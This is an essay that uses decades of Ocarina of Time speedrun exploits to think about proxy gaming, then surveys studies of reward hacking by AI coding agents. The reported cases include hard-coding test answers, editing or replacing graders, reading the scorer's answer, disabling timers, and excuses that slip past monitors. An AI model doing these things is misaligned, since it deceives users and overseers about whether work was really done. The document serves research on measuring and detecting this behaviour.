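Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. They post videos of their attempts to public leaderboards such as speedrun.com, which has collected more than 3.7 million runs in over 34,000 games, according to Guinness World Records' *Speedrun.com*. Completion time is a proxy for skilled play, in the sense of Goodhart's law. A short time indicates skill as long as players play as the designers intended, but players who care only about the time soon look for ways to bypass the intended play.

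Leaderboards sort runs into categories by their rules. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ones. In an "any%" run, the player may reach the ending by any means, including bugs (which players call glitches). A glitchless run must largely follow the developers' intentions, and a 100% run must complete the game fully. In a tool-assisted run, the player works out every button press in advance and a program replays them more precisely than any person could.

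Speedrunning records are useful for studying how exploits are discovered because the game doesn't change. A cartridge sold in 1998 still holds the same program, so any exploit players find in it today has been there since its release. Leaderboards also record when each improvement came and how large it was. No experiment has had AI models search one fixed environment for twenty years.

### Ocarina of Time, from five hours to four minutes

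Nintendo released *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* in 1998. The player controls Link, a boy who collects three Spiritual Stones to open the Door of Time, becomes an adult, clears temples for medallions, and then fights the villain Ganon. A normal player needs about 30 hours to finish, according to Digital Trends' *How Zelda*.

Between 2003 and 2005, speedrunners cut the *Ocarina of Time* record from about seven hours to five, mostly without glitches. Players already knew some important glitches, but Twin Galaxies, the authority on records at the time, banned them. Ray's *The Heartbreaking History of Speedrunning in 'Ocarina of Time'* follows the record from there to 2018, and the table adds one later exploit. The times after each exploit also reflect practice and smaller tricks.

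| Date | Exploit | Found by | Record before | Record after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2006 | Skip three temples | Japanese players | under 5 h | under 3 h 30 min |
| April 2007 | Use a bottle to create medallions | Acryte | about 3 h | 1 h 20 min (late 2008) |
| 2008 | Pass through the Door of Time | Mitijitsu | 1 h 20 min | 54:02 (early 2012) |
| February 2012 | Warp to the credits | ChristianF23 | 54:02 | 46:52 |
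| by April 2012 | Warp to the last fight | r0bd0g and sockfolder | 46:52 | 34:59 |
| February 2015 | Take a bottle from a closed chest | Skater82297 and others | 18:07 | 17:47 (May 2015) |
| October 2019 | Overwrite the game's memory | Glitches0and0stuff | 17:04 | 9:56 (February 2020) |

The first exploit in the table relies on an incomplete check. Before opening the way to the final castle, the game checks only for the Shadow and Spirit medallions. The designers presumably assumed that anyone with those two had earned the others. The check was a proxy for having cleared the temples, and players who could reach the right places early didn't have to clear them all.

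The second exploit relies on a counting error. When the player uses a bottle, the program updates the bottle's contents in the inventory, and it finds the right slot by counting from the button the bottle is assigned to. Bottles normally can't go on the sword's button, but players found a way to put one there. The count then lands on an item assigned to another button, and the program uses that item to decide where in the inventory to write the bottle's code. Acryte worked out that if that item is a particular broken sword, the program writes the code to the medallions, which gives the player both required medallions without entering a temple. Getting the broken sword still takes a long trading quest.

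The warps of 2012 began as a minor trick. ChristianF23 posted a video that showed how to skip cutscenes at the end of a temple by keeping control of Link while the game warps him out, then dying or going through a door before the warp finishes. The trick also changes where Link arrives, because the game picks his destination from a numbered list and the trick adds to the number. Within days, runners were using it to warp into the end credits. The list entry after the first dungeon turned out to be the collapse of Ganon's tower, just before the last fight, so runners could go almost directly from the start of the game to the end. They called this route "Ganondoor".

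The 2015 exploit gave players a quicker way to get the bottle that this route needed. Every item has a number. If Link picks up an item in a certain way and then runs up to a closed chest, the program replaces the number of the item he is about to receive with the negative of the number of the item in the chest. A chest in the first dungeon holds a map, number 65, and the program treats −65 as a bottle.

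#### Rewriting memory

The largest jump came from what runners call stale reference manipulation, a use-after-free bug in which a program keeps writing to memory that it has already given to something else. Suppose Link picks up a rock and walks into the next area. The game removes the rock from memory but still treats him as holding it, so it keeps writing the rock's position and angle where the rock used to be. If a new object has loaded into that space, these numbers corrupt it. The player can choose the angle value by turning Link to a precise angle before dropping the rock.

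A tool-assisted run on TASVideos, a site for such runs, uses this to take control of the program in a few steps:

- The player collects certain rupees (the game's money) and crosses between two areas several times, so that the right code loads into the space that the rock used to occupy.
- Dropping the rock at the right angle changes one instruction in that code, which makes the program jump to the place in memory where it stores the latest button presses.
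- The processor executes the button presses as instructions. Over six frames they tell the game to play the credits.

Human runners can't press buttons that precisely, so they store their instructions in advance, for example in the name they give Link at the start of the game.

In October 2019, an *Ocarina of Time* player called Glitches0and0stuff noticed that an object caught by a thrown boomerang had turned into a door. Within two weeks he was using this to edit the contents of chests. Two weeks after that, players ran their own code for the first time, and a month later they had full control. Phenixx Gaming's *Ocarina of Time World Speedrun Records Get Smashed* (2020) reports that a player called MrCheeze warped to the credits with tools on January 3, 2020, and repeated it on a real console on January 15. By February the record was 9:56. Guinness World Records' *Fastest Any% completion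 of Zelda* dates the later record of 3:50.950 to May 11, 2023. That time is about 1 percent of the five hours that runners needed in 2005.

Some other games have had similar jumps, but not all. In *Super Mario World*, SethBling finished in 45 seconds by throwing shells and positioning objects on the first level until the program jumped to the credits. The record in June 2020 was 41 seconds. In the original *Super Mario Bros.*, Andrew Gardikis first finished in under five minutes in 2010, and the record is still above 4:54, within a third of a second of the best tool-assisted run.

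### The gap between any% and glitchless records

Comparing the any% record with the fastest glitchless time gives a rough measure of how far the proxy has moved from intended play.

| Period | Any% record | Fastest glitchless time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | about 5 hours | about 5 hours (few glitches in use) | 1 |
| 2014 | 18:10 | 3:46:08 | 12 |
| 2017–2018 | 17:04 | 3:35:29 | 13 |
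| 2023 | 3:50.950 | 2:12:14 | 34 |

The ratio barely changed between 2014 and 2018 and then nearly tripled. Someone who started measuring in 2014 could have concluded from four years of data that the gap had stopped growing.

The glitchless times for 2014 and 2017 come from ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Ocarina of Time* leaderboard, which shows only each player's best run, so a faster run from 2014 may have disappeared when its owner improved on it. The 2023 glitchless time follows looser rules. If the table used the 2017 glitchless time instead, the last ratio would be 56, so the table probably understates the growth.

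The rules changed because players could not agree on what a glitch is. *Submission #8036* (SwordlessLink, 2023), a tool-assisted glitchless run, reproduces the definition they eventually voted for. The definition bans 29 techniques, including every exploit in the first table except the skipped temples. It does not ban outcomes, on the principle that "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends." A runner may walk outside the map's boundaries, or enter a castle by touching a misplaced entrance from below, because neither requires a banned technique.

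A stricter category also requires players to complete the main story quests. SwordlessLink's tool-assisted run for it took 3:26:38 (*Submission #8267*, 2023), compared with 2:03:41 under the looser rules. The same player used the same timing method for both runs, so the 83-minute difference is a fair estimate of how much of the intended game he could still skip under the looser rules, despite their long list of banned techniques.

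Perfect execution saves much less time than exploits do. The tool-assisted run under the looser rules, in which a program never misses a button, took 1:57:33 on the timing method that human runners use. That is 11 percent less than the human record of 2:12:14. Any% runners, who make mistakes but may use any exploit, save 97 percent.

Once someone has found an exploit, however, tool-assisted runs can show early on how fast human runs will become. The TASVideos run, made when code execution was still fairly new, took 6:37 from power-on. Human runners start the clock when Link first moves, which was about three minutes later in SwordlessLink's run. If the same adjustment applies, the tool-assisted time would be about 3:32, which the human record had not quite reached by 2023. But the previous official tool-assisted run was 13 and a half minutes slower, because nobody had found the exploit yet.

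### Forecasting the next record

If records improve in a regular pattern, an observer might be able to forecast them without knowing which exploit comes next. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, tested this on 1,731 world records in 25 categories. They included every category with at least 50 records from the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com in October 2022.

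They found that improvements shrink as a power of the number of records so far. If $R_t$ is the $t$-th record in a category, their model is

$$\log\log\frac{R_t}{R_{t+1}} = \alpha + \beta \log t + \varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary somewhat between categories and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that follows a bell curve. The typical improvement, as a proportion of the record, is therefore about $e^{\alpha} t^{\beta}$. With the average values that they estimated from the first 50 records, $\alpha = -2.48$ and $\beta = -0.93$, the first improvement is typically about 8 percent, the tenth 1 percent and the fiftieth 0.2 percent.

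To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category and forecast the size of all 1,481 later improvements. The average error was 0.59 percentage points, about a quarter lower than the 0.77 from always forecasting no improvement. On a measure that gives more weight to large misses, the error was only 4 percent lower, at 3.20 percent compared with 3.33. Most of that error comes from a few very large improvements, which every model predicted badly. In another test, they also forecast when records would fall and predicted each record eight weeks ahead. On the same measure, their error was about a fifth lower than that of forecasting no change.

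The model is therefore useful for ordinary progress but weak on the jumps that matter most here. Erdil and Sevilla noticed that some categories switch suddenly from slow to fast progress, but they left these "trend breaks" for later work because only a few of their series had one and none seemed to have two. However, reliable data on the site begin around 2010, and the longer history of *Ocarina of Time* appears to contain several trend breaks.

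After the discovery of stale reference manipulation, TheGamer reports, the runner Lozoots cut the record from just over 17 minutes to 12:59 in one run, an improvement of about 24 percent. In a typical category, the model's 95 percent range for the fiftieth improvement is roughly 0.03 to 1.6 percent. Under the model, a 24 percent improvement would have odds of about one in 300,000 if it were the fiftieth, or one in 10,000 if it were the twentieth. The model's noise allows surprises, but its tails seem far too thin for a discovery like this one.

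Whether speedrunning records appear to approach a floor depends on how much of their history goes into the fit. From the first ten records of each category, Erdil and Sevilla estimated an average $\beta$ of −1.30. When $\beta$ is below −1, improvements shrink so fast that their total stays finite. If every improvement had the typical size, a record would never fall below about 60 percent of its starting value. From the first 50 records, they estimated −0.93, which implies that records eventually fall to zero. That is impossible, since finishing a game takes some time. Erdil and Sevilla say they can't determine from their data whether the typical category has a floor.

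#### Why it isn't best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling would produce a different pattern. Erdil and Sevilla prove that when attempts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the number of attempts needed for each new record grows by a factor of about 2.7 on average. At that rate, 50 records would take about $10^{21}$ attempts. Every category in the data had at least 50 records, and the gaps between them were roughly constant or grew slowly. For comparison, *Ocarina of Time* has a total of 9,742 submitted runs by 1,919 players, according to *100% in 3h 44m 56s*, the page of one run on speedrun.com.

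Speedrunners therefore improve the distribution they draw from as they go. One possible explanation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who models progress as a search through combinations of existing ideas. If each new idea can join any subset of the earlier ones, $N$ ideas give $2^N$ combinations, and records can keep arriving at a steady rate. Erdil and Sevilla object that a model with a freely chosen rate of search can fit any series of records. They are right about the fit, but Jones's explanation can also be checked against the exploits themselves, because players recorded which tricks each one used.

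### Chains, tools and a few glitch hunters

Most of the major exploits in *Ocarina of Time* build on earlier ones. The bottle trick that creates medallions needed an earlier trick for putting a bottle on the sword's button. The warps needed a bottle in an unusual place, so a quicker way to get a bottle became valuable. The longest chain led to a route that runners call "Ganonfloor". Scott (2024), in *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes off the Most Competitive Ocarina*, traces that chain to a 2009 glitch that duplicates a room's floors and moving objects. In 2017 a runner called dannyb used the glitch so many times in one dungeon that the game crashed. He posted a video that puzzled other players for years.

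In 2024 a glitch hunter called Natalyahasdied explained that the crash happened because the duplicates had overflowed the space reserved for them and corrupted the data that describes the room's surfaces. With the right arrangement, a corrupted surface could become an exit to another part of the game. GamesRadar+'s *After 12 years, Zelda speedrunners just made Ocarina of Time's most popular* reports that MrCheeze worked out the numbers of the exits and that, after Natalyahasdied's suggestion, dannyb found the exit to Ganon's tower in three minutes. In the category that bans stale reference manipulation, the record fell from 12:57 to 10:52 by late February.

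Some of these chains could continue only once players had better tools. In 2007 players noticed an oddity involving bombs that resembled the boomerang glitch, but could not do much with it. The maker of the run on TASVideos says the difference 12 years later was the software for looking into the game's memory. The runner Savestate told Digital Trends that players had also written programs to simulate different arrangements of memory, and that emulators let them follow the game's code step by step.

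The number of players seems to have mattered less. Almost 2,000 people have submitted runs, but the same few recur among the discoverers. Glitches0and0stuff found both the room duplication of 2009 and the boomerang glitch of 2019, and MrCheeze contributed to both the credits warp of 2020 and the new route of 2024. Ordinary runners mostly practice and polish a known route. With some help from the bottle trick, they cut the record by 6 percent, from 18:10 in mid-2014 to 17:04 in September 2018. The record then fell by 42 percent by February 2020, mostly thanks to the memory exploit.

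Players also discover some exploits by accident. Forward and colleagues report that glitch hunters seldom use the standard methods for finding software bugs, such as feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs. Instead, they study how the program works, try to recreate odd events that others have reported, or repeat the same actions in case something goes wrong. In *The Wind Waker*, a later Zelda game, players suspected for years that they could get past a certain barrier. Then someone did it by accident, and it took more years for anyone to reproduce it. An automated search with more computation might have found some of these exploits much sooner.

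### Which kinds of exploit were predictable

People close to the game repeatedly underestimated how much was left to find. When Narcissa Wright set her record of 18:10 in 2014, people "virtually deemed" it impossible to beat (Rumphol-Janc, 2015, *Ocarina of Time Any% Speedrun Record Broken Again*), but it fell after nearly eight months. According to TASVideos, everyone had expected the Ganondoor route to remain the fastest. According to GamesRadar+, people had expected the 12:57 record of May 2023 to last a long time, but it also fell after about eight months. Each judgment was reasonable for the route that existed at the time, but a new discovery made it irrelevant.

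Once someone had found an exploit, it was easier to foresee where it would lead. Players who knew that they could change the destination of a warp immediately thought of the credits, and those who could write to memory were running their own code within a month. Memory bugs that let a user run code are also a familiar security problem, and runners had already used one in *Super Mario World*. An observer could therefore reasonably have guessed that *Ocarina of Time* contained one too, but not which objects would trigger it or how many years it would take to find.

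Forward and colleagues provide some evidence on how widely such knowledge applies. They took 237 glitches in four Mario games from a fan site and tried to match each with an entry in a standard catalog of software weaknesses. About a quarter of the glitches (58) didn't fit, so they created seven new types for them. Among the rest, one of the most common types was incomplete cleanup, in which the program fails to reset something that should no longer apply. The proportions of each type changed as the games grew.

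| Share of known glitches | Super Mario Bros. (1985) | Super Mario Bros. 3 (1988) | Super Mario World (1990) | Super Mario 64 (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled inputs and numbers | 50% | 28% | 14% | 5% |
| Errors of timing and state | 28% | 41% | 39% | 54% |
| Situations nobody planned for | 12% | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| Other | 9% | 11% | 31% | 19% |
| Number of glitches | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 |

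The most common type of glitch in *Super Mario 64*, with 17 examples, occurs when the program checks a condition but acts on it only later, after the situation has changed. None of the glitches in the three earlier games were of this type. In a famous example, Mario races a turtle called Koopa the Quick. The race begins when Mario comes near the turtle, but if he is in the air, the timer starts only when he lands. Players found a chain of cannons that carries him to the finish without touching the ground, so he wins with a time of zero seconds.

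Someone who had studied only the earlier games would have expected timing errors to be common in the new one, but would have seen no examples of this kind. Forward and colleagues suggest that Nintendo's programmers made fewer simple mistakes as their experience and tools improved, while larger programs created more ways for parts to interact. A reproduction of the code of *Super Mario 64* has over 600,000 lines, compared with about 8,000 for the original game. The glitch counts are approximate because they depend on what fans chose to document. Forward and colleagues also inferred the causes from how the glitches looked, without inspecting the original code.

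The same paper shows that an exploit's value depends on the proxy. In *Super Mario 64*, the program stores Mario's position as one type of number but checks for collisions with a smaller type. If he moves fast enough, the number wraps around, and the program treats distant empty space as part of the level. Building up enough speed can take 12 hours, so the trick is useless in an ordinary speedrun, but players who try to finish levels with as few button presses as possible use it.

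### How well the records represent other kinds of search

Famous games are heavily over-represented. Erdil and Sevilla chose their categories from popular games with many records, which excludes games whose players gave up early. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with 53 categories from the 1,000 most popular games, but those categories also needed at least 50 records each. *Ocarina of Time* is an extreme case even among famous games. Its history shows what a persistent search can find, but not how often searches find something similar.

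Players also split a category when they consider a glitch too strong. dannyb told Digital Trends that any% is the only main category of *Ocarina of Time* that lets players run their own code, because the community wants to preserve what made the others distinctive. In February 2024, the most active category, with 1,135 runners, was the one that bans stale reference manipulation. Runners of *The Wind Waker* recently found a way to run code that more than halved the any% record, and they had to write new rules, according to GamesRadar+'s *Legend of Zelda*. A category that bans such a glitch continues its earlier trend, and the jump appears only in another category, so the records of most categories look smoother than the search for exploits was.

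Speedrunners also regard glitches as legitimate, so they share them openly. Finders post videos, others explain what happened, and the runners who use the trick best rank highest on the leaderboards. Faked evidence is not accepted. A leading player of the five-hour era spliced separate runs into one video to show a shorter time, and moderators now check every entry for such editing. Without the long public trail that connects the crash of 2017 to the route of 2024, an observer would see only the drop in the record. Such a trail may be unusual, because an optimizer that gains from an undetected exploit has no comparable reason to publish it.

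## Do more capable AI models exploit their tests more often?

In Pan and colleagues' highway simulation, only the larger networks found the exploit. If released AI models followed the same pattern, each new generation would exploit its tests more often than the last. Several research groups have checked this by running many released models on the same tasks. More capable models exploited the tests less often in some comparisons and more often in others, partly because the tests differ in how much the results depend on skill and how much on willingness to cheat.

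### Tests that a model can pass honestly

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave models 154 hard programming contest problems. Each model worked in a folder that held the problem, most of the test cases and the script that runs them, so it could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. The researchers looked for edits to the test files, had other AI models judge the finished programs, and reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

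They first tested three companies' own coding tools. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 hard-coded answers in 0.7 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 2.1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none, although Gemini once changed the test script. The other nine problems had tests that reject some valid answers, so passing them honestly is difficult or impossible. GPT-5 hard-coded answers on four of these problems, Claude Sonnet 4 on three and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two.

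Gabor and colleagues then ran ten models in the same setup and compared each model's exploit rate with the share of problems it solved. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a clear outlier on the sound problems, with a high rate. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as ability rose. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates than Sonnet 3.7 on the nine ambiguous problems. Across all developers, the rate showed no significant trend over time.

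The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests 13 models on longer jobs, such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up a program. Every job can be done honestly, but the workspace also contains shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers next to the data. A program flags exploits by checking the log of each run against fixed rules. A manual check of 50 flagged runs confirmed 47 as exploits, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found none.

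| Model | Jobs done correctly | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% |
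| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |

Ability and exploit rate are only weakly correlated in this table (0.26). The correlation rises to 0.61 without the two Claude 4.5 models, which are among the most able and never used an exploit. The apparent strength of the relationship therefore depends heavily on two models from one company.

### Tests that only a cheater can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided the problem of identifying exploits by changing the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one version, a test might require the answer 3 where the instructions imply 2. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any model whose program passed had therefore broken these rules.

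Zhong and colleagues report that, among eight models, the more capable ones generally cheated more. On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5, the most capable, passed 76 percent by cheating when one test was altered and 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. Anthropic's models were an exception, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Cheating was much rarer on the 103 contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 percent when one test was altered.

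The models also cheated in different ways. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the contradictory software tasks, they edited the tests more than 79 percent of the time. GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods, such as counting how often the test had called a function and changing the answer on the second call. Making the tests read-only therefore worked particularly well against Opus 4.1, but it did not block the subtler methods.

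Gabor and colleagues object that many of these exploits correct a faulty test, which a user might want. The objection has some force, although the models had explicit instructions not to do this. A high exploit rate on impossible tasks is better evidence that a model will ignore instructions in order to pass a test than that it will cheat when it could solve the task honestly.

### Tests that penalize poor work

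A third method compares visible tests with hidden ones. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check combinations of the same features. The researchers measured reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

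Nearly every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests. The stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller. The gap also grew with the size of the program. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

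In one case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. A later version was a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and printed their stored outputs. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure used only the visible scores, so it kept the table.

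But such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share information. An honest but weak programmer could make the same mistake, so the gap reflects skill as well as cheating, and it's unsurprising that stronger models had smaller gaps. Ability wasn't decisive, though, since Claude Code running Opus 4.6 had gaps of 43 to 48 points. Zhao and colleagues also measured ability with MMLU, a general knowledge test that is a crude guide to programming skill.

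A larger search budget did not reliably shrink the gap, and it often widened the gap among the worst runs. On these tasks, increasing the search budget therefore had a different effect from using a more capable model.

### Ability and inclination

A model must be both able and inclined to exploit its test. Pan and colleagues trained every network to maximize a flawed proxy, so training rewarded any exploit a network found, and the comparison was mainly about what training could find. A released model already has habits from earlier training, which differ between developers, and it can often pass the test honestly.

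The effect of honest ability is easy to underestimate. Suppose two models are equally inclined to cheat, and each tries to do so on a fifth of the tasks it can't solve honestly and on no others. The weaker model succeeds in 30 percent of these attempts and the stronger one in 90 percent.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved honestly | 40% | 90% |
| Easy tasks passed by cheating | 3.6% | 1.8% |
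| Hard tasks solved honestly | 5% | 30% |
| Hard tasks passed by cheating | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Impossible tasks passed by cheating | 6% | 18% |

The stronger model cheats half as often on easy tasks, more than twice as often on hard ones and three times as often on impossible ones. The published results differ in roughly the same way. Zhong and colleagues removed the honest solution and counted only successful cheating, so the cheating rate they measured rises with ability. On EvilGenie's sound problems, a more capable model can pass more often without cheating.

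The best evidence that inclination matters comes from two DeepSeek models in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and first learned from the same text, but their later training relied mainly on example answers for V3 and on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. R1-Zero completed only slightly more tasks correctly, but it used exploits in 13.9 percent of cases (95 percent range 10.0 to 18.5), compared with 0.6 percent for V3 (0.1 to 2.6). Because the later training differed in several ways, we can't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. The comparison still shows that models of similar ability can have very different exploit rates.

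*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) suggests how models might learn to search for leaked answers. Developers often build training tasks from the history of a real software project, and careless preparation can leave the finished solution in the files. A model that finds it earns the reward and learns to look again. Gui tested nine models on 20 hard tasks after removing the later history and blocking internet access, so there was no answer to find. Eight of the nine still searched for one, in the project's history or elsewhere on the computer. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, apart from one query that Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui calls the behavior "a *learned shortcut*" and not a sign of intelligence, but this is an interpretation, since the study did not examine how developers had trained the models.

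Gui's results also show no consistent relationship between a model's ability and how often it searched for answers. Among nine of the tasks, Kimi K3 searched on three and the older Kimi K2.7 on none, but GLM-5.3 searched on three and its lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, on five. With only three runs per task, these differences could be partly luck.

Developers can also train against the exploits they know about. According to Gabor and colleagues, Anthropic tested its models on coding tasks prone to reward hacking and published the results in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests 5 percent of the time, and an automated classifier flagged 14 percent of its runs. Both figures were 1 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Gabor and colleagues found no reward hacking by Sonnet 4.5 in their own tests, which gives the improvement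 some independent support. But Anthropic has not released the tasks and gives few details about the classifier, so outsiders can't tell how far the result extends to exploits that Anthropic did not look for.

### Harder tasks and subtler exploits

When the exploit rate falls on a fixed set of tasks, models may still be exploiting tests on harder ones. Gabor and colleagues say they can't rule this out, because models exploit less as they solve more problems, and the study used the same problems while the models improved.

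In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, each job had a harder variant with more data, tighter limits and extra checks but the same opportunities to cheat. The typical honest solution took 23 steps in the harder variant, up from 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 and 1.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The increases for the two Claude models are not significant individually, but the pattern across models is clear. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, most models also cheated more as the games got harder, for example when they had fewer guesses in Wordle.

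By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy. This makes sense if models compare the difficulty of cheating with the difficulty of working honestly. An impossible task can't be passed honestly at any skill level, so a more complicated program only makes cheating harder. On a solvable task, extra difficulty makes honest work less attractive while the shortcut stays just as easy.

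Exploits can also become harder to detect. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to find the cheating in transcripts that the researchers knew contained it. The monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on larger software tasks. In one missed case, an agent justified the wrong behavior as a way to stay compatible with older software, and the monitor accepted this explanation. If more capable models give better excuses, monitors will catch fewer cases even if the models cheat just as often.

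The fixed rules of the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* may also miss strategies that nobody anticipated. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because any pass is proof of an exploit. Detecting the planted exploits in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* doesn't depend on a monitor's judgment either, but researchers can only plant exploits they already know.

### Predicting the next model's rate

A model's cheating rate varies too much between tests for a single number to describe it. Here are some of the published figures for GPT-5.

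| Test | Rate of exploits |
|---|---|
| EvilGenie, problems with sound tests | 0.7% |
| ImpossibleBench, contest problems with contradictory tests, strictest prompt | 1% |
| ImpossibleBench, contest problems with one altered test | 2.9% |
| EvilGenie, nine ambiguous problems | 44% |
| ImpossibleBench, software tasks with contradictory tests | 54% |
| The same tasks, with the option to stop and call for a human | 9% |
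| ImpossibleBench, software tasks with one altered test | 76% |
| ImpossibleBench, contest problems with contradictory tests, loose prompt | 92% |

Changing the prompt lowered the rate of test exploitation on the same contest problems from 92 to 1 percent. In an evaluation that Gabor and colleagues cite, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs, or 2.3 percent. That rate is close to some figures in the table and very far from others.

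How a model behaves with one kind of exploit doesn't predict very well how it behaves with another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested 12 models on 21 text games with four kinds of planted exploit. The table gives the share of three-game sequences in which a model used the exploit at least once, for five of the models and three of the exploits.

| Model | Open a hidden file with the solution | Use a bug in the game's code | Read the opponent's private instructions |
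|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% |

In tests with hidden files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever cheats, while Grok 4.1 Fast cheats most of the time. When the game's code has bugs, the two are about equally likely to cheat, so the hidden-file results alone don't show how prone each model is to cheating in general. The bug figures come from only about 25 sequences per model, so small differences between them mean little.

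Suppose a researcher had fitted a straight line to the exploit rates and success rates of the 11 models in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that came out before the Claude 4.5 series. On that line, the exploit rate rises by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra point of success. The line would have predicted exploit rates of about 8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, the other two models in the benchmark, but the measured rate was zero for both.

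A line fitted to Anthropic's models alone would have predicted no better. Only two of them came before the 4.5 series, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an exploit rate of 0.6 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.9 percent. Continuing that rise gives about 7.5 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 11 percent for Opus 4.5. The rate has since fallen, so it is reasonable to expect a low rate from the company's next model on similar tasks, but only if the company trains it in a similar way, which can't be guaranteed from ability scores. Even where the measured rate was zero, the data are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3 percent, or 13,000 exploits in a million jobs.

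In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to infer a general effect of scale from differences in reward hacking between models, because such comparisons don't separate a model's size from its training, prompts and architecture, or from the choice of tasks. They want reports to state whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers decided what counts as an exploit, and whether the behavior continued after they closed the loophole.

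Exploit rates fell among Anthropic's models and rose among OpenAI's reasoning models, but neither trend is evidence that greater ability itself makes models more or less likely to cheat. A trend line fitted to hard-coded answers and edited tests also can't predict exploits that target the evaluation system itself if none of the models measured had attempted any.

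## Have recent AI agents used kinds of exploit that earlier measurements missed?

Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and those models could only write text for a reward model to score. Agents that write and run code often work on the same computer as the program that scores them, so they may be able to read or change that program.

### Reading and replacing the scorer

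METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that copied the scorer's answer and tampered with the scoring. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer calculated the correct answer, compared it with the program's output and timed the program. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program found and returned the answer the scorer had already calculated. It also switched off a step that the timer relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. On programming contest problems, o3 replaced the grading function with one that always reported success.

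Earlier cases of reward hacking often had an innocent explanation. METR's example is an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners without knowing how people meant it to be played. That explanation doesn't fit o3 on at least some tasks. After o3 planned one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. On other tasks, though, o3 reliably judged that its exploits were what the user wanted, and METR thinks the model may have seen some tests as games that reward unconventional solutions.

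METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores. It knows of only one person who cheated in this way, but people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the tasks. METR found exploits in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. It may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also be harder. A developer who had measured o3 only on HCAST would have badly underestimated how often the same model cheated on RE-Bench.

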